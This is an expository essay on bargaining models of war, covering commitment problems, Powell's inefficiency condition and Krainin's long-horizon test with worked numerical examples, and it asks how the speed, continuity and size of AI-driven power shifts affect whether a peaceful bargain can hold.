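# Speed and size of power shifts in bargaining models of war, and fast AI capability growth

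## The bargaining model of war and the meaning of AI takeoff

Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to explain why the parties to a dispute sometimes fight when they could reach an agreement and avoid the losses of war. One explanation is that power is shifting between them. The side growing stronger may be unable to make believable promises to the side growing weaker, which may then prefer to fight early. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up this explanation because AI could cause large shifts in power between states, or between people and AI systems.

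### War payoffs and the bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the puzzle its standard form. Both sides know before a war starts that it will be costly, so they would do better to agree at the outset to whatever settlement the fighting would eventually produce. Leaders may be irrational, or they may order wars whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens. Fearon accepted that these causes matter but set them aside to ask what could stop two rational, unified parties from finding a deal.

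A small example shows why a deal should exist. Two sides, called the rising side and the declining side because their relative strength will change later, dispute a territory worth 1. Let *p* be the rising side's probability of winning a war begun now, and *d* the fraction of everything in dispute that fighting destroys. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, each side has an even chance of winning a territory worth 0.8, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. This is its war payoff, the amount it can expect to secure by force whatever the other side does.

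The two war payoffs add up to 0.8, while the territory is worth 1 without a war. The difference of 0.2 is the bargaining surplus, which the sides can share if they stay at peace. Both sides prefer peace to war under any split that gives each more than 0.4, so the bargaining range for the rising side's share runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

If the rising side were much stronger, with *p* = 0.9, its war payoff would be 0.72 and the declining side's would be 0.08. The bargaining range would run from 0.72 to 0.92. This is a large shift, but the range is as wide as before because its width depends only on *d*. An unequal balance of power is therefore not a reason for war in itself, because the weaker side still prefers its worse deal to fighting.

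Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can be risk-seeking, meaning that it would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. The stakes must be divisible, so that a split within the bargaining range is possible.

The last assumption does not always hold, since some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon granted that indivisible stakes could in principle explain a war, but gave them less weight than other causes. Most disputes involve several issues, so the parties can offset an indivisible one with money or concessions on others. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. Fearon thought that when leaders refuse such arrangements, the obstacle is usually domestic politics and convention.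 Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Suppose the territory in the example must go whole to one side. War gives each side an even chance of winning a damaged territory, for an expected value of 0.4, while a coin toss gives each an even chance of winning an intact one, for an expected value of 0.5, so both should prefer the toss. They may still not agree to it because the loser could refuse to hand over the territory and fight for it instead, which is a problem of keeping promises.

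### Payoffs over time

Power shifts take time, so the example needs more than one round. Suppose the territory yields benefits worth 1 in every period, where a period is the time between one chance to renegotiate and the next. If two governments renegotiate at an annual summit, the period is a year.

People generally value benefits now more than benefits later. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's benefits relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, next period's benefits count for 0.9 and those of the period after for 0.81. The whole stream, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, sums to 1/(1 − δ) = 10. In Powell's version of the model, war settles the dispute permanently, and the winner receives the entire stream from then on, less the fraction *d*. Each side's war payoff in the even contest is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, and the bargaining surplus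 is 2, ten times the earlier per-period figures of 0.4 and 0.2.

The discount factor limits what a generous offer today can achieve. When δ = 0.5, the whole stream is worth 2, so an offer of all this period's benefits gives a side half of the total value. When δ = 0.9, the same offer gives it a tenth. A patient side therefore cares mostly about the later terms, which today's promises may fail to fix. The discount factor also depends on the length of the period. A side with a δ of 0.9 from year to year has a δ of about 0.991 from month to month, so it looks more patient when it can renegotiate more often.

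### Why rational sides still fight

If a bargaining range always exists, something must prevent the parties from agreeing on a division within it. Fearon found two convincing explanations, of which private information is the more familiar. Each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, so the two may disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each values war at 0.8, and no division of 1 gives 0.8 to both. Bargaining also fails if each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, because each then expects 0.56 from fighting, and the two amounts add up to 1.12.

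Ignorance alone does not explain the war, though, because the two sides could share what they know. Their incentives to mislead each other prevent this. A side that overstates its strength may get better terms, so its opponent discounts what it says. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan and turned down repeated offers of compromise. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian error by announcing the quality of its forces, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it meant to win might have made winning less likely.

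Private information explains some wars poorly. Powell pointed out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength well. Britain's path to war in 1939 is also hard to explain this way. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims throughout the 1930s, but it moved towards war as it grew surer of them. In a purely informational account, better knowledge should have led to a settlement.

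Fearon's other candidate is the commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists but one side would later have reason to break it. This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Suppose both sides in the even contest know that *p* will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in the next period and stay there. The rising side offers the declining side 0.45 of the territory's benefits for ever and keeps 0.55. Both would gain, since each can expect only 0.4 per period from a war now. Once *p* reaches 0.9, however, the rising side can secure 0.72 by force, so it will reopen the deal rather than go on accepting 0.55. The declining side can then hope for at most 0.28 and may have to settle for close to 0.08, depending on who sets the terms. Either is less than the 0.4 it can expect if it fights today.

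The rising side can try to make up the difference in advance by giving the declining side everything in the current period. If the declining side is patient, this may not be enough. Powell's inefficiency condition, which compares the one-period power shift with the bargaining surplus, identifies cases in which it cannot be enough. A war that the declining side starts to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position is a preventive war.

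Older accounts of preventive war tended to explain it by decline alone: a state sees a rival growing, expects an attack one day, and strikes first. Fearon objected that this does not explain why the two states fail to reach a deal. The rising side does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to buy the other off, and a later war would be as wasteful as an earlier one. If an outside authority could enforce a long-term deal, the two could agree on one however steep the decline. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", as nobody can hold the rising side to better terms. The declining side cannot commit itself either. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not worsen and it would not need to fight now.

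The Gulf War of 1991 illustrates the distinction. Fearon noted that even an Iraqi conquest of Saudi Arabia would not have led to an invasion of the United States. The war aimed to prevent a single state from gaining lasting leverage over the price of oil. The argument also doesn't depend on suspicion of the rising side's character. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing army, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans might have suited everyone. But they could not have relied on it, because a stronger Russia could easily have pressed harder there, whatever it had intended when it made the promise.

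It is less certain how much history this explains. Fearon cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but was more cautious about 1914. Fearon thought that fear of Russian growth made Germany more willing to take risks but did not cause the war by itself. This is a reasonable way to read the model in general, since it isolates one pressure towards war that usually acts alongside others in real cases.

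### What takeoff means

Preventive war is one of several commitment problems. Others arise when striking first brings a large military advantage, or when the disputed object is a source of strength. Powell argued that "large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power" are the common mechanism behind all of them. Many people expect AI to bring about a shift like this during what is usually called takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

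*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out two well-known definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it by duration, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined it by economic growth, and called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. The two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently because, as Sarma and colleagues observed, capabilities might advance rapidly inside a laboratory while the economy outside has barely changed.

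Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any economic growth on record, so the term can be misleading. The essay *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff might take less calendar time than an abrupt one because each advance in AI helps produce the next. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a smooth takeoff to Mount Everest, which rises continuously, with no point much higher than those next to it, but is still too steep to ski down safely.

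An analysis of bargaining has to separate how fast growth is, whether it is continuous, and how far it goes. The hypothetical paths below apply these properties directly to *p*, the rising side's chance of winning, and each starts from 0.5.

| Path | *p* in successive periods | Periods taken | Largest one-period shift | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick climb | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
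| Late jump | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Long climb | 0.5, 0.51, 0.52, … 0.9 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Early halt | 0.5, 0.6, then level | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The quick climb and the late jump take the same amount of time and end at the same point, differing only in continuity. The long climb is as steady as the quick climb and goes just as far, but at a tenth of the speed. The early halt matches the quick climb for one period and then stops. Calling any of these simply "slow" or "fast" would hide a difference that might matter to the side that is losing power.

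AI never improves in a perfectly smooth line. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studied the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and stressed that it moves in steps. Each improvement must be complete before it can contribute to the next, and a single trip round the loop may take months or years. Growth is therefore continuous if its steps follow a steady trend, and discontinuous if it suddenly jumps above that trend. If each year's new model has been adding 0.05 to *p*, another 0.05 is continuous even if it arrives overnight, while an addition of 0.4 is discontinuous.

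How far AI capability grows is a separate question from how fast it grows. Ord's mathematics includes paths that would reach infinity by a fixed date, but Ord expects any real process to depart from them and probably to level off. The early part of a curve can be extremely steep whether the plateau lies just above human ability or many orders of magnitude beyond it. In either case, the rising side's power is limited because *p* cannot exceed 1, however capable the AI becomes.

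Discussions of AI and war tend to conflate the speed, continuity and size of power shifts. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, Goldstein (2025) applied the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems, and identified "rapid and discontinuous increases in AI capabilities" as one source of commitment problems. That phrase combines speed with continuity, whereas Powell's "large, rapid shifts" combines speed with size. Policies can affect these properties separately. A cap on monthly capability growth limits speed, while a halt at a fixed level of capability limits size. Does whether a bargain can hold depend on how fast power shifts, whether it shifts steadily or in a jump, or how far it shifts in the end?

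## Testing a single large jump in power

The late jump, in which *p* stays at 0.5 and then rises to 0.9 in a single period, is the simplest of the four paths to test. The declining side decides only once, in the last period before the jump, whether to fight at the old odds or accept a deal and bargain at the new odds from then on. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell worked out when no deal can be good enough to prevent the fight, and applied the result to war in more detail two years later.

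### Deriving the inefficiency condition

Powell found the condition by comparing models of events that seem to have little in common. In one, a rich elite that has lost power stages a coup during an economic crisis, because a coup will cost too much once the economy recovers. In another, rebels go to war while the government is temporarily weak. In a third, a minor party that happens to win office expects to lose the next election, so it protects its policies with rigid procedures that make them work less well. In each model, two sides are dividing a continuing flow of benefits, and neither can commit to a future division. Either side can lock in a share, but only by destroying part of the total, and the side that does so is strong now but expects to be weak soon.

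To see how this leads to war, suppose *p* = 0.3, *d* = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Both sides know that *p* will jump by 0.30 to 0.6 in the next period and stay there.

If the declining side fights now, it wins with probability 0.7, and the winner keeps nine tenths of the stream. The declining side's expected payoff from war is 0.7 × 0.9 × 20 = 12.6, or in symbols (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ). The rising side has to offer it at least this much to avoid war.

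It can hand over part of that in the current period, but no more than 1, which is everything the territory yields before the next round of bargaining.

The rest has to come from promises, and the declining side will believe a promise only if the rising side would still want to keep it after the jump. By then the rising side could get 0.6 × 0.9 × 20 = 10.8 by force, so it will not accept less. That leaves at most 9.2 for the declining side, which is worth 0.95 × 9.2 = 8.74 today because the payoffs start a period later. In general, the most the rising side can credibly promise is δ[1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*)]/(1 − δ).

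The declining side can therefore get at most 1 + 8.74 = 9.74 from peace. It expects 12.6 from war, so it fights. The rising side expects only 5.4 from that war. It would rather give up 12.6 and keep the remaining 7.4, but it has no way to deliver the 12.6.

With a jump of 0.10, however, a peaceful deal is possible. The rising side can secure only 7.2 after the jump, which leaves 12.8 for the declining side, worth 12.16 today. Adding the current period's benefits gives 13.16, which is more than 12.6.

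Powell's inefficiency condition is a rearrangement of this comparison. The rising side's war payoff is 5.4 now and 10.8 next period, which is worth 10.26 today. The power shift, measured in war payoffs, is therefore 10.26 − 5.4 = 4.86. War is certain because this is greater than the bargaining surplus, which is 20 − 12.6 − 5.4 = 2. With the smaller jump, the shift is 1.44, which is less than the surplus, so the condition is not met.

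If *p* never changes, the condition cannot hold, however unequal the sides are. Next period's war payoff then equals this period's, and discounting makes it worth slightly less, so the shift is negative.

### How large a jump makes war certain

Putting the three amounts together and simplifying gives a test for any single jump. War is certain if

(1 − *d*)[1 + δΔ − (1 − δ)*p*] > 1.

In the example, the left side is 0.972 for a jump of 0.10 and 1.143 for a jump of 0.30. The threshold is a jump of about 0.13.

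As δ approaches 1, a single period's benefits become a negligible part of the total, and the starting value of *p* no longer affects the threshold for war. For very patient sides, war is certain if Δ is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). The table gives this threshold for several costs of war, next to the threshold for the less patient sides in the example.

| Cost of war (*d*) | Threshold for very patient sides | Threshold with δ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.3 |
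|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None: no jump is large enough |

Whether a jump in power leads to war depends on how destructive war would be as well as on the size of the jump. A jump of 0.2 makes war certain between patient sides if war would destroy a tenth of what they are disputing, but not if it would destroy a fifth. Avoiding a more destructive war saves more, so the rising side has more with which to compensate the declining side. Once war would destroy half of the total, no jump can meet the condition, because *p* would have to rise by more than 1.

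The late jump does meet the test, but only narrowly. With the values used earlier for that example, *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.8 × 1.31 = 1.048. If war destroyed 0.3 of the total instead of 0.2, a peaceful deal would be possible.

Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the largest possible jump also depends on where *p* starts. From 0.5 the largest jump is 0.5, and patient sides can avoid war over it if war would destroy more than a third of the total. A deal can therefore exist even when the rising side is about to become unbeatable. If *d* = 0.4, an unbeatable side can secure only 0.6 of each period's benefits by force and may leave the other 0.4 to the declining side, which could expect only 0.3 from an even fight today.

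That result assumes war stays equally destructive after the jump, which may not be true. A side that gains an overwhelming advantage might also win quickly and do little damage. Suppose war's destructiveness falls from 0.4 to 0.05 as *p* rises from 0.5 to 1. The unbeatable side can then take 0.95 by force, which leaves at most 0.05 for a declining side that could have expected 0.3 from fighting earlier. The formula with a single *d* would wrongly imply that peace was possible. The general condition avoids this mistake because it compares war payoffs, which depend on both the odds of winning and the damage.

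It also matters whether the damage is permanent. In the formula, war reduces the benefits by the same fraction in every later period. If war instead destroys a fixed amount once, such as two periods' worth of benefits, the share of total benefits lost depends on how patient the sides are. That loss is a tenth of a stream worth 20 (δ = 0.95) but a fiftieth of a stream worth 100 (δ = 0.99). As δ approaches 1, the share lost becomes negligible, and a jump of any size makes war certain. Powell thought a lasting fraction was perhaps the more natural assumption. It seems to fit well when a war permanently reduces a population, but poorly when people can repair the damage within a few years.

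Advance warning does not help avert war in this model. Suppose both sides know ten years ahead that the jump is coming, and the rising side gives away all its benefits in the meantime. The declining side can accept them and still attack in the last period before the jump, because it then faces the same choice as if it had received nothing. Since the declining side cannot commit to not attacking, the rising side has little reason to be generous.

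An uncertain jump can also cause a war, because the general version of the condition depends on the rising side's expected war payoff in the next period. A 50% chance of a one-off jump of 0.30 therefore has the same effect as a certain jump of 0.15, which is enough to cause a war in the example.

The condition is a mathematical result, but it is unclear how often real jumps in power are this large and how many international disputes resemble the model. Powell noted that shifts caused by differences in economic growth seem too small to lead to war in this way, but added that it is hard to choose realistic values for such a simple model. The direct evidence was strongest for legislatures, where a party can gain or lose the powers of the majority in one election.

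### First-strike advantages

Power can also jump when neither side's forces are growing. Suppose that two equally strong sides each have a 60% chance of winning if they attack first and a 40% chance if the other does. Let *f* be the amount that striking first adds to a side's chance of winning, and that being struck first takes away. Here *f* = 0.1, so striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by 2*f* = 0.2.

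If war destroys a tenth of the total, a side that attacks first can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of each period's benefits. To remove the temptation to attack, a peaceful split would have to give each side at least 0.54, or 1.08 in all, which is more than the 1 available. In general, no split removes the temptation for both sides if 2*f*(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*. This is the patient version of the one-jump test with 2*f* in place of Δ, so the thresholds in the table apply here too.

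Powell explained why the two tests match. A side that bargains instead of attacking gives its opponent the opportunity to attack first. Its own chance of winning drops from 60% to 40%, as it would if the opponent had suddenly become stronger. Both sides would still prefer an even split to a war, but neither can promise not to strike.

The two kinds of jump add up. If the declining side can strike first now and the rising side could strike first next period, war between patient sides is certain once (Δ + 2*f*)(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. With *d* = 0.1, the threshold for Δ + 2*f* is about 0.11. If Δ and 2*f* are each 0.06, neither reaches the threshold alone, but their sum of 0.12 exceeds it.

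*f* is easy to overestimate because a successful surprise attack does not always decide the war. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) gives the examples of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. Leventoğlu and Slantchev thought that surprise matters more within a single battle, which may then end the war, as when the Spartans destroyed the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami. The test depends on the effect on the outcome of the whole war, which may be much smaller than the first day's damage.

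### War below the threshold

The inefficiency condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. If a jump in power exceeds the threshold, war is certain within the model. If the jump is smaller, the condition does not rule out a peaceful deal, but war could still occur.

One reason is that the test assumes the rising side hands over everything in the current period, which it may have no reason to do. In Powell's preventive war game, the declining side can attack or propose new terms, and the rising side can refuse the terms and keep its present share. If that share is 0.3, the declining side receives 0.7 in the period before the jump instead of 1. In the worked example, this lowers the threshold from 0.13 to about 0.12. The difference disappears as the sides become more patient, because a single period then matters less.

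The terms after the jump make a bigger difference. The test allows the declining side to receive the entire surplus from then on, while the rising side gets only its war payoff. In the example with a jump of 0.10, the declining side needs about 70% of the later surplus to prefer peace. If the rising side sets the terms and keeps the whole surplus, the threshold falls from 0.13 to about 0.02, and the jump of 0.10 would cause a war. Powell found the same sensitivity to the terms when the jump comes from a concession that strengthens the other side. If the side demanding changes also sets the terms, a jump of any size can lead to fighting between patient sides, even when war remains costly.

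War can also occur without any shift in power, because deterrence costs money, which most bargaining models leave out. Suppose two patient sides together spend 0.15 of the total in every period on deterring each other, while a war would destroy 0.1 of it and let the winner disarm. At least one side would then do better by fighting. Powell quoted a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying permanently ahead of Soviet forces could "drive us to war". Eisenhower apparently thought deterrence would work but might be too expensive to continue indefinitely.

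Domestic politics can have a similar effect. A faction in power may choose war over a good settlement if victory would improve its chances of staying in office. Powell treated this as a commitment problem inside the country, since the rival faction cannot commit to compensating the leaders for giving up that advantage.

### The limit on what can change hands at once

The test also depends on the rising side having no more than one period's benefits to give away. In the example with a jump of 0.30, the declining side requires 12.6 and can rely on receiving 8.74 later, so the rising side would have to give it 3.86 immediately but has only 1. With another 2.86 in savings, the rising side could prevent the war without making a promise it would later want to break.

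*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013), a survey of formal models, shows that, in general, war does not occur if both sides know everything relevant and there is no limit on immediate payments. This is true even when power is shifting and neither side can make binding commitments. War reduces the total the two sides have to divide, so some payment always leaves both better off than fighting would, and paying it at once avoids the need for trust. Commitment problems therefore lead to war only when something restricts these payments.

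The restriction often comes from the nature of the asset. Baliga and Sjöström considered a country that is rich because of its skilled workers. It can give away the goods they produce this year, but it may have no peaceful way to give away their skills, which a conqueror might be able to exploit. Suppose this year's output is worth 1 and the future work of its engineers is worth 9. An attacker with an even chance of winning and a war cost of 0.5 can expect 4.5 from an invasion. If this is the attacker's last good opportunity, the country cannot buy it off with this year's output. Land could be restricted in the same way if there is a taboo against transferring it in peacetime.

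A government that lacks the money today might be able to borrow it. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang argued in *War with Sovereign Debt* that the standard model greatly understates what a rising state can pay. In their illustration, each year's benefits are worth 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and a war costs half a year's benefits. A state that will have an even chance of winning after the shift can count on future benefits worth about 9. If it could borrow against all of them, it could offer about ten times as much as the standard model allows.

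Debt helps because the rising state makes its promise to a lender instead of to its rival. The declining state receives its compensation in cash, so it does not need the rising state to keep its word. The lender does, and the two accounts differ on whether it can expect repayment. Baliga and Sjöström assumed that bankers would refuse to lend because nobody can force a sovereign state to repay. Krainin and colleagues assumed that the state repays whenever it can, because a default would cut it off from future credit. That assumption is plausible for ordinary government debt, but less convincing for a state that is about to become powerful enough to do without its lenders.

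Even with reliable repayment, borrowing prevented only some wars in their model. It meant that a larger jump in power was needed to cause a war, but interest could make the loans too expensive, and lenders were reluctant to finance a rise that might not happen. Unlikely but extreme shifts were therefore more dangerous than likely, moderate ones of the same expected size. A guaranteed jump of 0.05 and a 10% chance of a jump of 0.5 have the same expected size, but a lender who relies on the second may not be repaid in nine cases out of ten. Krainin and colleagues gave the example of a nuclear weapons programme, which has a fairly low chance of success in any one period but would greatly change the balance of power if it succeeded.

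### How a war over shifting power ends

In the models described so far, war ends the dispute by eliminating one of the sides. Leventoğlu and Slantchev objected that most wars do not end this way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without a total military victory. The two sides in those wars eventually made an agreement they had failed to make at the start. If the commitment problem was still there when they agreed, it cannot have prevented an earlier agreement. An explanation based on commitment therefore has to show how fighting removes the problem.

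They answered that fighting destroys the resources that make a surprise attack tempting. They modelled war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. In their example, two equal sides start with resources of 30 each and dispute a prize worth 12, for a total of 72. Each battle destroys 1 unit of each side's resources and carries an 18% chance that one side collapses and the other takes everything that is left. The sides share this risk equally if both fight, but if one attacks while the other is observing a truce, the side under attack bears all of it.

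The sides fight 12 battles and make peace before the thirteenth if neither has collapsed. By then they have together used up 24 in resources, twice the value of the prize. If they split the remaining 48 equally, each has 24, which is less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the beginning.

They cannot stop one battle earlier because neither could trust the other to keep the truce. At that point each would hold 25 under an equal split, but a surprise attack would be worth about 28.3. If the attack failed to win the war outright, the two sides would make peace in the next period anyway, so the attacker would risk little. After the twelfth battle, each holds 24 and a surprise attack is worth slightly less, because the sides have less left to win and a failed attack would lead to six more battles before the next chance for peace.

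The threat of a long war protects the truce, so the prospect of an early peace weakens it. From the sixth period onwards, the two sides could have settled at any time if each had been able to credibly threaten a fight to the finish. Neither could, because both knew they would stop at the next good opportunity.

This shows that a commitment problem can explain both the start and the end of a war, but how many wars it explains is less clear. In the example, each battle carries an 18% risk of collapse, so only about 9% of wars would last long enough to reach the negotiated peace, whereas nearly two thirds of the historical wars ended short of total victory. This gap does not refute Leventoğlu and Slantchev's account, because they chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data.

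Their example is also about the advantage of surprise, not a side growing stronger. They expected the result to carry over because both cases involve a large, rapid shift in power. But using up both sides' resources does not necessarily stop one side from growing. A declining side that fights to prevent a jump may have to keep fighting until it has destroyed the source of its rival's growth, or until the war is so costly relative to what remains that the jump no longer exceeds the threshold.

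## Testing a slow rise that lasts a long time

Figures for the great powers support Powell's doubt that economic growth shifts military power fast enough to meet the inefficiency condition. Between 1816 and 1990, the largest shift between two of them in one year was 6.8 percent, for Britain and Russia in 1925–26. Only 0.73 percent of pairs not at war moved by more than 5 percent in a year. If a shift of 6.8 percent means that *p* rose by 0.068, it would make war certain between very patient sides only if the war would destroy less than about 6 percent of what they were disputing, and few leaders could expect a war between great powers to destroy so little.

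A rise can also last for decades. If a state's *p* grows by 0.01 a year, each year's increase may be far below the threshold. But after thirty years *p* has grown by 0.30, as much as in the single jump that made war certain in the earlier example.

### Looking past the next period

Powell's original model of preventive war, from the 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*, does include long rises. The rising side's chance of winning goes up by the same amount in each of a fixed number of periods and then stays level, and both sides know this in advance. Each side has its own cost of fighting, whereas in the version used so far war destroys a fraction of the total. Powell showed that if both sides are patient enough, they are sure to fight when the rise in one period is greater than the sum of their costs. With costs of 0.05 each, that means a rise of more than 0.10 per period. This condition doesn't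 depend on the number of periods, so a rise of 0.01 per period falls short of it whether the rise lasts for three periods or thirty.

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, derived a broader condition for war that a slow rise can satisfy if it lasts enough periods.

The proof starts from the fact that the rising side can always wait and fight later. If it will be able to secure a certain amount by force thirty periods from now, any peaceful arrangement must leave it with at least that amount then. The arrangement must therefore be worth at least the discounted value of that amount to the rising side today. The declining side could in principle get everything else, including all the benefits of the intervening periods. War is certain if the declining side can expect more than this from fighting now.

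War is certain if the declining side's current war payoff, plus the rising side's highest discounted war payoff at any later date, exceeds the value of the whole stream. Powell's condition is the special case in which the later date is the next period.

Suppose that *p* starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.01 in each of 30 periods, ending at 0.6. Let *d* = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, so the whole stream is worth 100. The declining side can expect 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63 from a war now. If it stays at peace, it can get at most all the benefits from the first 30 periods, worth about 26. After that, the rising side can secure 54 by force, which leaves at most 46 for the declining side, worth about 34 today. The total from peace is at most about 60, which is less than 63, so the declining side fights.

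As fractions of the whole stream, the same comparison is 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.99³⁰ × 0.6 = 1.03, which is greater than 1. The one-period test gives 0.91 at the start of this path and lower values as *p* rises, so it never reaches 1, the level at which war would be certain.

With δ = 0.95, Krainin's test no longer rules out peace. The 0.54 that the rising side can eventually secure is thirty periods away, so it is worth only about 0.12 after discounting. That side's discounted war payoff is highest in the next period, at about 0.27, and the sum is 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90.

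A peaceful deal exists in this case. The rising side could give the declining side 80 percent of the benefits in the first period, lower that share by about one percentage point per period until it reaches 54 percent, and then give 36 percent for ever once power has stopped shifting. At every stage the declining side would do exactly as well as by fighting, and a slightly larger share would make it better off. With δ = 0.99, the same scheme would require 152 percent of the first period's benefits. Each loss of 0.01 in the chance of winning lasts for ever, and a patient side values those lost future benefits too highly for a single period's benefits to make up for them.

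Krainin also showed that a power shift may cause war only after some delay. Suppose *p* rises from 0.30 to 0.32 over 20 periods and then by 0.01 in each of the next 28, again reaching 0.6. With *d* = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, Krainin's sum is 0.96 at the start but 1.02 in period 20, just before the faster rise. War is therefore certain by then, although power has been shifting for 20 periods without one.

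Both sides gain from waiting in this example because they enjoy 20 periods of undamaged benefits before the war. A war at the start would be worth 63 to the declining side and 27 to the rising side. If the rising side hands over three quarters of the benefits until war begins in period 20, the declining side can expect about 63.7 and the rising side about 28.1. A long peace during a power shift is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the shift will be peaceful.

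### Why slowness helps only impatient sides

When both sides are so patient that they care about the end of the rise almost as much as the present, the number of periods no longer affects the result of Krainin's test. War is certain if the total shift exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold as for a single jump. For example, if war would destroy a tenth of the total, a rise of 0.30 makes war certain whether it takes one period or a thousand.

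A slower rise therefore makes this kind of war less likely only through discounting. It moves the rising side's future strength further away, where it counts for less, and the declining side can enjoy generous terms for longer. This helps less when δ is closer to 1. In the example in which *p* goes from 0.3 to 0.6, a steady rise makes war certain if it takes up to 7 periods with δ = 0.95, 37 with δ = 0.99, and 377 with δ = 0.999.

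The four hypothetical paths introduced at the beginning show how patience changes the comparison between steady and sudden growth. All start from *p* = 0.5, and war would destroy a fifth of the total. The figure below for each path is the highest value Krainin's sum reaches, and war is certain if it is above 1.

| Path | Total shift | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late jump (0.4 at once) | 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
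| Quick climb (4 steps of 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Long climb (40 steps of 0.01) | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Early halt (1 step of 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With δ = 0.9, only the late jump makes war certain, so a steady climb is safer than a jump of the same size. With δ = 0.99, the quick climb also makes war certain, and with δ = 0.999, even the long climb makes it certain. The early halt stays below the threshold of 1 however patient the sides are, because its total shift is 0.1, less than the 0.25 needed.

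These figures assume that both sides know the whole path in advance, which is a strong assumption for a rise that lasts forty periods. Doubt about whether the rise will continue makes war less likely. In the example with 30 steps of 0.01 and δ = 0.99, if there is a 50% chance that the rise will stop at 0.4 after ten periods, Krainin's sum falls from 1.03 to 0.99 and war is no longer certain. The declining side may prefer to wait and see whether its rival keeps growing.

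The discount factor can also include the chance that the dispute will stop mattering. If two sides with a δ of 0.99 believe the territory has a 4% chance of losing all its value in each period, they should behave as if δ were about 0.95. A patient government might therefore accept a slow decline if it doubts that the dispute will last.

### How the length of a period changes the result

The one-period test can give different answers about the same growth, depending on how often the two sides renegotiate. Suppose *p* rises by 0.15 a year for two years, from 0.3 to 0.6, with *d* = 0.1 and a yearly δ of 0.95. The table shows the results of both tests for this growth at the start of the first year. As before, a figure above 1 means war is certain.

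| Terms revised | Rise per period | δ per period | One-period test | Krainin's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Every quarter | 0.0375 | 0.987 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Every month | 0.0125 | 0.996 | 0.91 | 1.12 |

Dividing the year into shorter periods also divides the power shift, but the bargaining surplus hardly changes because it covers the entire future. If the periods are short enough, steady growth fails the one-period test however steep it is, but a sudden jump can still pass because it always happens within a single period.

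Monthly talks do not make the two-year rise safe. During the rise, the rising side can hand over at most two years' benefits, about a tenth of the whole stream, whether in two instalments or twenty-four. After that, it can secure 0.54 of each period's benefits by force. The declining side can therefore get at most 0.51 of the stream by staying at peace, compared with 0.63 from a war now, however often the two sides talk.

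This largely explains why Powell and Krainin reached different conclusions about slow shifts. Powell compared the shift in one period with the cost of war, and yearly figures for the great powers make that shift look small. But growth too small to cause war by that test may still make war certain when the declining side looks further ahead. The yearly figures also give no reason to treat a year as the right period, since governments can reopen a deal at any time.

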